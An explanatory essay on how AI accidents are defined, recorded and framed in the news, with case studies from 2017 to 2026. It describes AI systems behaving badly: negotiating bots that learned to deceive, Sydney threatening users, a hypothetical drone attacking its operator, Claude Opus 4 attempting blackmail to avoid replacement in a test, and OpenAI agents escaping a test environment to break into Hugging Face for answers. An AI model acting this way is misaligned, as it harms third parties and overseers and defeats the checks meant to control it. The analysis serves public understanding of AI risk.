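# How the public and the media read AI accidents as evidence about AI risk

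## What counts as an AI accident, and how does the public hear of one?

An AI accident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes, or nearly causes, harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and an AI agent (a model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps without a person approving each one) deleting a company's files when it was meant to tidy them. People disagree about who is to blame for such accidents and what they suggest about the future. A number of researchers believe that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity will be destroyed or permanently lose control over its own future, and much of the disagreement is about whether accidents are early signs of that risk.

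Three readings of AI accidents are common. On the loss-of-control reading, an accident shows that AI systems pursue goals in ways their makers cannot reliably prevent. On the negligence reading, it shows that a company failed to take ordinary precautions. On the publicity reading, the company staged, exaggerated or exploited the event to make its product look powerful. Commentators offered all three readings after agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. All three can be true of the same accident, since a firm can be careless with a system that is also hard to control and then use the accident to promote it.

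### Accident, incident, hazard and near miss

Much of the vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes events that caused harm from events that could have. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, and the term includes near misses. The most severe category is the AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be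 unable to cope using its own resources.

The OECD uses the term "incident" rather than "accident". Its definition differs from the ordinary idea of an accident because it includes deliberate misuse, such as fraud using a cloned voice, and excludes near misses.

Some writers on AI safety dislike the word "accident" because it can sound minor, or blameless, as if nobody could have known. An outcome that a developer foresaw and accepted as a side effect is arguably not an accident at all. The alternatives also have problems. "Recklessness" presumes fault before anyone has investigated, and an engineer who does not feel reckless may conclude that the warning is meant for someone else. "Disaster" also covers deliberate attacks. Defenders keep "accident" mainly because newcomers tend to assume that the danger of AI lies in bad people using it, and the word distinguishes harm that nobody wanted.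 It probably suggests blamelessness less than its critics fear, since air crash investigators use it all the time and often find that the accident was avoidable.

Other bodies define AI accidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in public databases and recent laws, which differ most clearly on whether to count events that did no harm in the end.

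| Body or law | Term | What it requires | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI incident | Actual harm | Count as hazards |
| AI Incident Database, a public archive | AI incident | An alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | Count |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public archive | AI incident | A public event that causes or could cause harm | Count |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Do not count |
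| California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by the model | Count only in some cases of deception |

People can agree on every fact of an event and still disagree about whether it was an "AI incident", because definitions differ. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and reaches another company's server, and an engineer stops it before it reads or damages anything. The AI Incident Database could list this as an incident, and the OECD would class it as a hazard. It would not count as a serious incident under the EU's definition, so it would not have to be reported as one. In California the developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed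 to provoke that behaviour, and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Harm, test results and scenarios

California's exception for tests reflects another distinction that headlines can blur. A headline about an AI "going rogue" may be based on actual harm, on misbehaviour that researchers found in a test, or on a scenario that somebody imagined. Actual harm shows that a system failed with the safeguards it had at the time. A test shows what a system does under conditions that the testers chose, sometimes to provoke it. The result can reveal a real tendency but is little evidence of how often people will encounter it. An imagined scenario is an argument, and its worth depends on its premises.

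Incident archives mix reports of individual cases with safety tests and composite entries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. The search returned two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Of those twelve, six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests in which testers had drawn out harmful replies, and three were composites, including a warning from the American Psychological Association and a statement by OpenAI about its users. The estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six individual cases cannot account for that increase, so nearly all of it must come from entries about many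 people at once. A news story reporting a five-thousandfold rise would therefore mislead readers, even if it quoted the numbers correctly.

Records of AI incidents also include many harms that are only imagined. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined the OECD's public incident monitor in August 2024, when it still sorted news with older software, and found that it marked 25% of its incidents as a "future threat". The share was 35% among US incidents that affected workers and 70% in arts and entertainment. Researchers who want to count only what happened have to filter these out. The coding instructions in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, exclude harms that are only feared but include harms alleged in a lawsuit. This is a sensible rule, though an allegation does not establish that the harm occurred.

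### From a company's logs to a headline

Most accidents with AI agents first appear as entries in a log. Companies that provide AI models screen inputs and outputs with automatic filters, run slower classifiers over suspicious exchanges, and review pooled logs from time to time. These tools miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Signs of trouble may be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the firms that build products on the model, so no single company sees them all. Harm spread thinly over many users may never trigger an alert, and comes to light only if somebody complains. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. AI has no widely adopted system for this, and many near misses probably go no further than the logs.

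If the company does notice an accident, its engineers have the fullest record anyone is likely to get of the agent's instructions, permissions and actions, and of which safeguards were on at the time. Even this record can be incomplete, because some agents' memory systems make their steps hard to trace and privacy limits what a firm may log. Whether the accident is better read as loss of control or as negligence depends on these details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can neither analyse an incident nor hold the developer to account while the records stay inside the firm.

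The law makes little of this public. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the European authorities have no mandate to pool or publish these reports, and that neither the Californian law nor the New York law that applies from 2027 requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reports. Unless a victim, an employee or an outside researcher speaks first, the public hears of an accident when the company decides to disclose it, and companies have reasons both to disclose accidents and to keep quiet.

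A company that discloses an accident usually does so in a press release or blog post, so it writes the first account. It chooses what to call the event, which cause to put first and how much technical detail to give. Reporters on a deadline may have little else to work from. They add context and outside comment and shorten the account, and an editor writes the headline. By this stage "an agent with network access that nobody had meant to leave open" may well have become "an AI that escaped". Both phrases can describe the same event, but a reader who sees only the second doesn't learn that the access was left open by mistake, which would support reading the accident as negligence.

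### What the incident databases add and lose

Incident databases consist mostly of news coverage, so they are not an independent check on it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from a summary and then article by article. If the articles disagree, the system uses the most common label, so an event first classed as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles read like reports of a hazard. Another model writes the title and summary and assigns the severity from three articles, which the system picks by their outlets' rank in their countries.

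So the wording of press reports decides the category. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones will probably be entered as a separate event. Technical investigations commonly take weeks, so the careful account of an accident may be recorded separately from the first, hurried one, or not at all. The OECD does not verify the reports, and it gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor records, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

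People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors group them by incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, almost all of them through English-language reports. The number of reports attached to an incident is no guide to how much attention it received, because one prolific contributor may have submitted most of them. In a roundup of early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) said that scams using deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) were prominent in its new entries because they were prominent in the press, and it stressed the value of reporting in languages other than English. It also reported a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents.

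Public archives of AI incidents capture sudden, alarming events more easily than gradual harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on three such archives for 1,331 incidents involving children, lists dependency on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble among the harms that rarely produce an event to report. Every case reached the archives through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's account in their own words. The effect of this bias on the argument about accidents is easy to overlook. A break-in by an AI agent is recorded as an incident because it has a date, a victim and a culprit, while the harm from a million slightly worse decisions goes unrecorded.

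Rising totals need the same care. According to Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues object that a raw count runs together how widely people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how likely a harm is to get into the record. In effect the count is a product:

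recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

If use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to cover mishaps, the number of reported incidents quadruples even though no system has become more dangerous. To address this, Mengesha and colleagues use a method from epidemiology. They estimate harm and exposure separately, compare how fast each is growing, and give no answer where the data are insufficient. In a talk, the OECD (2026) makes a cruder correction by measuring incidents as a share of all AI-related events in the news. The number of incidents in its monitor is rising, but this share is stable. That undercuts the claim that the rising total by itself shows AI getting worse, but AI could still be getting worse because the share is measured against news about AI rather than use of it.

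### How one event grows or shrinks in the telling

Two ideas from research on media and risk help explain how an event gets its reputation. The first is framing, which means choosing what to stress in describing an event, and so suggesting what caused it and who should answer for it. The second comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that the public response to an accident depends on its signal value, meaning how much it seems to reveal about future danger, apart from the harm it did. A train crash that kills many people may change few minds because people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign that the experts do not have the technology under control.

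The third, from Kasperson, Renn and colleagues in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), describes how information about a hazard changes as it passes through what they call stations, such as scientists, reporters, officials, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. People's reactions then lead to further effects, such as lawsuits, new rules, lost sales and distrust of related technologies, which can far exceed the original damage. The framework applies equally when stations play a risk down.

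In 2018 Reuters reported that an experimental hiring tool at Amazon had marked down women who applied for jobs. Ledford followed the later coverage, in which some reports blamed sexist data and others, working from the same facts, wrongly described the tool as better than human judgement. The story has low signal value if the cause was one company's old personnel records, which better data would fix, but high signal value if any system that learns from past decisions will copy past prejudice, because every employer with such a tool then has a problem. The AI Incident Database later recorded the story as Incident 37, and researchers who look it up there also find the reporters' framing.

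AI accidents have the features that Slovic tied to high signal value. The technology is unfamiliar, even its makers don't fully understand how it works, and some of them warn of catastrophe. Even a harmless near miss should therefore carry a large signal. Signal value measures only what people infer from an accident, so a high value doesn't show that the inference is sound.

### What the news says about AI risk

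In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract and classify the negative impacts of AI in each article. The resulting dataset contained 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries. Societal risks, chiefly lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI, appeared in 14.2%, harmful content in 8.29%, existential risks in 7.24% and environmental risks in 1.86%. Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than outlets on the left (9.1% against 6.8%).

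These figures suggest that the press writes about much besides doomsday, but they are less informative about accidents. The team reported only six of its twelve categories because GPT-4o classified the others too poorly, and one of the dropped categories covered system failures, safety problems and service disruptions. Among the impacts that the team checked by hand, GPT-4o had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. The team could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it wanted. Paywalls were a main obstacle, so the sample contains few articles from newspapers that charge readers.

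*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, applied a different list of risks to 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time the model's labels matched human coders' labels well. The list has a category for safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which was not among the leading topics in any country. Its share of articles was highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%), while the share for economic and environmental harms ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa.

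The team also sorted 7,893 articles from 69 US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets wrote about misuse of AI most often, in 43.1% of their articles, followed by left-leaning outlets at 36.2%. The right worried about governments making AI "woke", while the left worried about far-right propaganda. The language about failures of AI systems was less partisan, but the two sides still described different dangers. Left-leaning outlets wrote about products that do not work well enough, such as ChatGPT, which they described as having crude guardrails that break easily. Right-leaning outlets wrote about systems that might work too well and lead to loss of control over civilisation or human extinction.

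That looks like an early form of the negligence and loss-of-control readings, split by party, but the evidence is too weak to rely on heavily. The contrast over failures rests on examples the team chose, not on a count of frames, and outlets on the right supplied only 5.8% of the US articles, or roughly 460. Both studies also come from the same team, news source and period, so the higher share of existential risk on the right in the 27-country sample is not independent confirmation. The period ends in October 2024, well before the breach of Hugging Face.

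The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports from the OECD's monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take a growing share of the coverage, some take a shrinking share, and others have a share that rises and falls. A theme's share can shrink even as the number of reports about it rises, if total coverage grows faster, so a harm can become less prominent in the news while becoming more common.

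## How were AI accidents before 2026 read, and did the readings hold up?

Five stories about AI going wrong spread widely between 2017 and 2025, and the first reports can now be checked against better evidence. Only one, a car crash in Arizona, is known to have killed anyone. The others were a research experiment, a chatbot that threatened its users, a hypothetical scenario that an officer described as fact, and a safety test. Reporters compared the experiment and the hypothetical scenario to the *Terminator* films, in which an AI called Skynet turns on humanity.

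### Facebook's negotiating chatbots (2017)

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which described an experiment in teaching chatbots to bargain. Pairs of chatbots divided a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each chatbot had its own hidden values for the items, and both scored zero if they ended with different versions of the deal. The researchers first trained the chatbots to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made the chatbots fluent but too willing to compromise. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

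At this stage the agents practised negotiating with each other. When the training adjusted both agents at once, their messages drifted away from human language because the score didn't reward good English. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when one bot wrote "i i can i i i everything else", it meant that it would take three items and leave the rest. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one of the two agents fixed and returned to the human examples after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

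The press began covering the drift at the end of July. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) recounts that several publications called the bots "creepy", the British newspaper The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian broadcaster Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". One headline collected in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) described Facebook's engineers panicking and pulling the plug. The story also fed a quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Musk had called AI the biggest risk and had said a few days earlier that Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of it. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* opened with that exchange, which made the experiment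 look like evidence for Musk's view.

The alarming reading was wrong. Nobody panicked, and the researchers changed the training and carried on. Sneha (2017) reported in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* that Dhruv Batra, one of the team, explained this in a public post within days. The drift in the bots' language had not surprised the researchers. Rash (2017) pointed out in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that it had happened in earlier experiments and that a Facebook blog post had explained the possibility. The bots were not formidable negotiators either, since the version that bargained hardest reached a deal with human partners in only 57.2% of conversations, compared with 76.5% for the version that just imitated people.

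The same paper reported that some agents feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The people in the training examples had mostly been honest, so the agents seem to have developed the tactic by pursuing a high score. This happened in a toy game and was no cause for alarm in itself, but it is more relevant than the garbled English to the worry that AI systems do things their makers did not intend.

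People kept sharing the shutdown story after it was corrected, and four years later Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) was still answering social media posts that presented it as recent. In early 2026, headlines again warned of a secret language when AI agents on Moltbook, a discussion site where only bots may post, appeared to ask for encrypted channels that people could not read. The explanation this time was probably different. The Facebook bots had drifted from English because they were learning to get a higher score, whereas the Moltbook bots ran on finished models that were no longer learning. Kahn argues that the Moltbook bots were imitating the science fiction and internet chatter in their training data, which Batra thought must include the coverage of his own experiment. People may also have written some of the posts. A researcher who traced the most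 widely shared screenshots linked two of them to accounts marketing messaging apps and found that a third showed a post that did not exist.

Such stories are not always nonsense. Agents that train together have developed private signals in several experiments, and Kahn expects that future agents which learn continuously from one another might do so in ways that people struggle to monitor. Moltbook also posed a more ordinary danger. The security firm Wiz found an open database there with 1.5 million of the keys that programs use to log in to online services.

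### The Uber crash in Tempe (2018)

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

Some people immediately treated the death as a warning about the whole industry. MIT Technology Review's *What Uber’s fatal accident could mean for the autonomous-car industry* (2018) reported that some were asking whether companies were moving too fast. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog demanded a national moratorium on testing self-driving cars on public roads. It republished a USA Today report by della Cava (2018), *Uber Self-Driving Car Kills Arizona Woman*, under a headline about the "worst fears of the new tech". It also republished a Detroit News report, *Uber Self-Driving Vehicle Hits, Kills Pedestrian*,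 in which Senator Ed Markey called for robust safety rules and a Consumer Watchdog spokesman blamed Arizona for having almost no regulations.

The local police took the opposite view. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road and that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018) repeated this in Fortune. The Chronicle's headline, which Phoenix New Times later quoted in an article critical of Moir, said that an early probe showed "no fault by Uber". An update to *Uber Robocar Kills Pedestrian, Despite Presence of Safety Driver*, in the respected engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, also said that, judging by video from the car, Herzberg had darted out too quickly for either the car or the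 operator to react.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to reach its conclusions. Its report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
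| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, in the next lane and not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in its path, recognised an emergency, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

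The system detected Herzberg but failed to predict where she was going. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's past movements with a goal assigned to objects of that type, such as driving along a lane. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her past movements, so it treated her as stationary or travelling along the next lane and did not recognise that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people who cross away from a crosswalk.

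The one-second delay was also Uber's decision. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it programmed a pause for the system to check the hazard or the operator to take over. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The car could have stopped if the system had identified the hazard earlier. At 44 mph, braking as hard as Uber's software allowed, it needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching Herzberg. The system had first detected her more than twice that long before the crash.

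The operator could also have stopped the car. Records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone, and she spent 34% of the moving part of the trip looking down towards it. The video that had seemed to clear Uber was misleading because it made the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before the impact, but the operator had a clear line of sight to her for at least 5.6 seconds. When the police recreated the scene four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. Driving at only 5 mph made this easier, but the NTSB still concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

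The dismissive reading was wrong on its main point. Moir was right that Herzberg had crossed where she shouldn't have, and the NTSB counted this as a contributing factor, along with the drugs in her blood. But the NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced further failures to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The company had no dedicated safety manager, had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators looking at their phones. It had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, because that and Uber's self-driving system could interfere with each other. In a simulation by Volvo, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors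 worked perfectly, but the simulated benefit was large.

The critics' claims about Arizona held up better, although they made them before the facts were known. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight of testing as another contributing factor. It recommended requiring developers to submit a safety plan for review, but it did not conclude that self-driving cars in general were too dangerous to test. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported that the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an accident because he considered it foreseeable.

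Of the three common readings of AI accidents, negligence best fits Uber's fatal self-driving crash. The software did what Uber had designed it to do, but the design was inadequate. The courts dealt only with the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that prosecutors had declined to charge Uber and that the death forced other companies to slow their push towards driverless taxis.

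### Microsoft's "Sydney" (2023)

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and began letting members of the public try it. In some conversations the chatbot, which became known by its internal name, Sydney, made manipulative remarks or threats, including to kill users or report them to the police. Nobody investigated Sydney as the NTSB had investigated the Uber crash, and much of the evidence is screenshots that users posted online.

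Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, so anyone who took them at face value was mistaken. The more common mistake may have been to conclude from this that the episode didn't matter. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, an essay by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern, describes how people came to treat Sydney as a joke. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, regarded the behaviour as a bug that his team could easily patch. Users set Sydney's outbursts to music and shared them as memes. In August 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

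Gwern objects that the patches changed one product's behaviour without fixing whatever had caused it. A year and a half after the Sydney episode, users were reporting similar personas in models from other companies. The most striking examples came from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained to be polite. Gwern thinks later models learned the persona from articles, posts and screenshots about Sydney in their training text. A chatbot that searched the web could also find descriptions of Sydney and begin to imitate it.

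This evidence is anecdotal, so it cannot show how often the behaviour occurs. It may also be less worrying than it seems, because a model that has read thousands of pages about Sydney can imitate Sydney on request, as it can Sherlock Holmes, without having the original's fault. Gwern anticipates this objection and predicts that people will blame any later Sydney on the user's prompt, which will sometimes be correct. Even so, the claim that Microsoft had fixed a minor bug was too confident, because a patch to Bing could not change what other models had learned from the episode.

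People who took Sydney seriously and people who laughed at it mostly agreed on what it had said. They disagreed about whether it was a warning shot, a limited accident that persuades many doubters to take much larger risks seriously. Gwern argues that calling an event a warning shot is an interpretation, and worries that harmless near misses make people complacent.

### The drone that killed its operator (2023)

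In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reproduces part of the society's original summary of his talk. The summary describes "one simulated test" in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The operator sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

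Hamilton told the story of a drone going rogue in a simulated test to warn against relying too much on AI, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Others took it as proof of a larger danger from AI. Vice (2023), which first reported that the test had taken place, connected the story to a paper co-written by a researcher affiliated with the AI company Google DeepMind. The paper argued that an AI pursuing a goal by unintended means was likely to cause a world-ending catastrophe. The War Zone, a site that covers military technology, said the anecdote sounded like something from the *Terminator* films. Aviacionline, an aviation news site, wrote that the media had treated the story as confirming science fiction's predictions of doom.

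No such test had taken place. On 2 June the society added a note in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokeswoman also denied any simulation had happened. Vice changed its headline and text twice that morning, first after the Air Force's denial and again after the society's statement. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found Instagram posts repeating the story three days after the correction.

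The argument did not depend on the retracted evidence. If a drone is scored only on how many targets it destroys, an operator who forbids some strikes is an obstacle, and so is the tower that relays the operator's orders. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. In The War Horse, a news site about the military, Stratton and Kehrt also note that his correction did not rule out the scenario.

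A simulated drone can attack its operator only if the programmers have included the operator as a possible target and left the drone free to fire. Even a genuine result would therefore have depended heavily on how they built the test. The alarming reading was wrong about the facts, but readers who concluded from the retraction that the underlying worry was baseless also went too far.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test (2025)

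The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. In one of the reported tests, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, the prompt also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In some runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement.

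The engineer, the affair and the company were all fictional, but some of the coverage read like a report of a crime. The Decoder, a news site about AI, said in its headline that Claude had blackmailed an engineer. Its article explained that this was a test, but also described the model as "showing a mind of its own". Axios was more careful in its headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), which claimed only an ability, and its article said that the emails were fictional. Axios also reported that Anthropic had put a model on the third of its four risk levels for the first time. It explained that this was largely because the model might help people make biological or nuclear weapons, but a hurried reader could easily have thought the blackmail was the reason.

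The system card contained most of what a reader needed to correct the headlines. Doug Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read* quotes the card's statements that the model nearly always described its extreme actions openly and that the behaviour did not seem to reflect a tendency "present in ordinary contexts". The programmer Simon Willison, who called the episode "proper science fiction", quotes the card's statement that such actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model.

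Quartz, however, quotes the card's statement that the model would "often" attempt blackmail in these scenarios. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had built the scenario to bring out the behaviour.

A contrived test can still be informative. The published descriptions of the prompt include no instruction to blackmail anyone. The model found the compromising fact in the emails and connected it to the threat of replacement. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived", but concluded that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning when the testers gave it a motive to survive and closed off the ethical options. Anthropic wrote that all the versions of the model it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" to preserve themselves, and that extreme actions, though rare, were more common than in its earlier models. The artificial set-up alone does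 not explain that increase, unless the earlier models faced easier tests.

The test showed that the model could resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would in real use. The headlines were wrong to report the blackmail as a real incident, and dismissing it as a model following a script would also be wrong.

### How far the corrections travelled

The alarming accounts of the Facebook bots, the drone and Claude misstated what had happened. The police chief's dismissive account of the Uber crash was wrong about whether anyone could have prevented it. People were wrong to fear Sydney's threats themselves, and too quick to accept that a patch had fixed the problem. These five stories are notorious rather than representative, so they cannot show whether the public is more often too frightened of AI accidents or too relaxed about them.

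Reporters could easily have avoided some of the errors by reading the original documents. The Facebook paper came out weeks before the headlines about it, and Anthropic's caveats were in the same document as the blackmail test. The Uber error was harder to avoid. The police chief, the most authoritative source available at the time, was wrong, and investigators took many months to analyse the car's data, which held the decisive evidence.

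The last column of the table is mostly indirect evidence, because none of the fact-checks or later reports on these cases measured how many people saw the correction compared with the original story. Posts that repeat a false claim years later show that the claim survived, but not what share of its first readers still believe it.

| Case | Harm, test or hypothesis | First reading | Corrected reading | Did the correction travel as far? |
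|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook chatbots, 2017 | Research experiment; no harm | Engineers panicked and shut down bots that had invented a secret language | The researchers changed the training to keep the bots close to English | Not measured; posts still presented the story as recent in 2021 |
| Uber crash, 2018 | Real harm: one death | Police: nobody could have avoided it. Critics: the industry was moving too fast under weak rules | An attentive operator could probably have avoided or softened it; Uber's safety culture and the state's weak oversight contributed | Not measured; news reports repeated the NTSB's findings in 2023 |
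| Sydney, 2023 | Threats by a chatbot in public use; no known physical harm | A menacing AI, or a funny bug that was easy to patch | It could not act on its threats, but users later reported similar personas in other models | Not measured |
| Air Force drone, 2023 | Hypothesis | A drone killed its operator in a simulation | Nobody ran the simulation; the scenario was a thought experiment | Not measured; Vice corrected its story within hours of the denial, but Instagram posts repeated the claim three days later |
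| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Test with invented people and emails | An AI blackmailed an engineer to avoid replacement | The model attempted blackmail in a scenario built to provoke it | Not measured; the caveats were in the system card from the start |

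## How was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents read?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and they left OpenAI's closed test environment to look for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. Unlike the Air Force drone's operator and the blackmailed engineer, who were fictional, Hugging Face was a real company, and it had called the police. Commentators soon agreed on the outline of the event but disagreed about whether it was mainly evidence about AI agents or about how OpenAI had run its test.

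### What became known, and when

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it and alerted the authorities, according to The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), a round-up of press comment. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

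On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the models were its own. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier that month, and the other was more capable and unreleased. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Models Were Told To Misbehave* cites a Bloomberg source who counted three models, one deliberately left without some of the usual safety training. OpenAI had also relaxed the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full abilities.

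Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that the company was still investigating. People who wrote about the breach in July therefore had little information beyond two companies' statements, and they could not tell how closely OpenAI had been watching its agents. Part of the answer came on 28 July, when Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI had failed to notice an attack lasting days.

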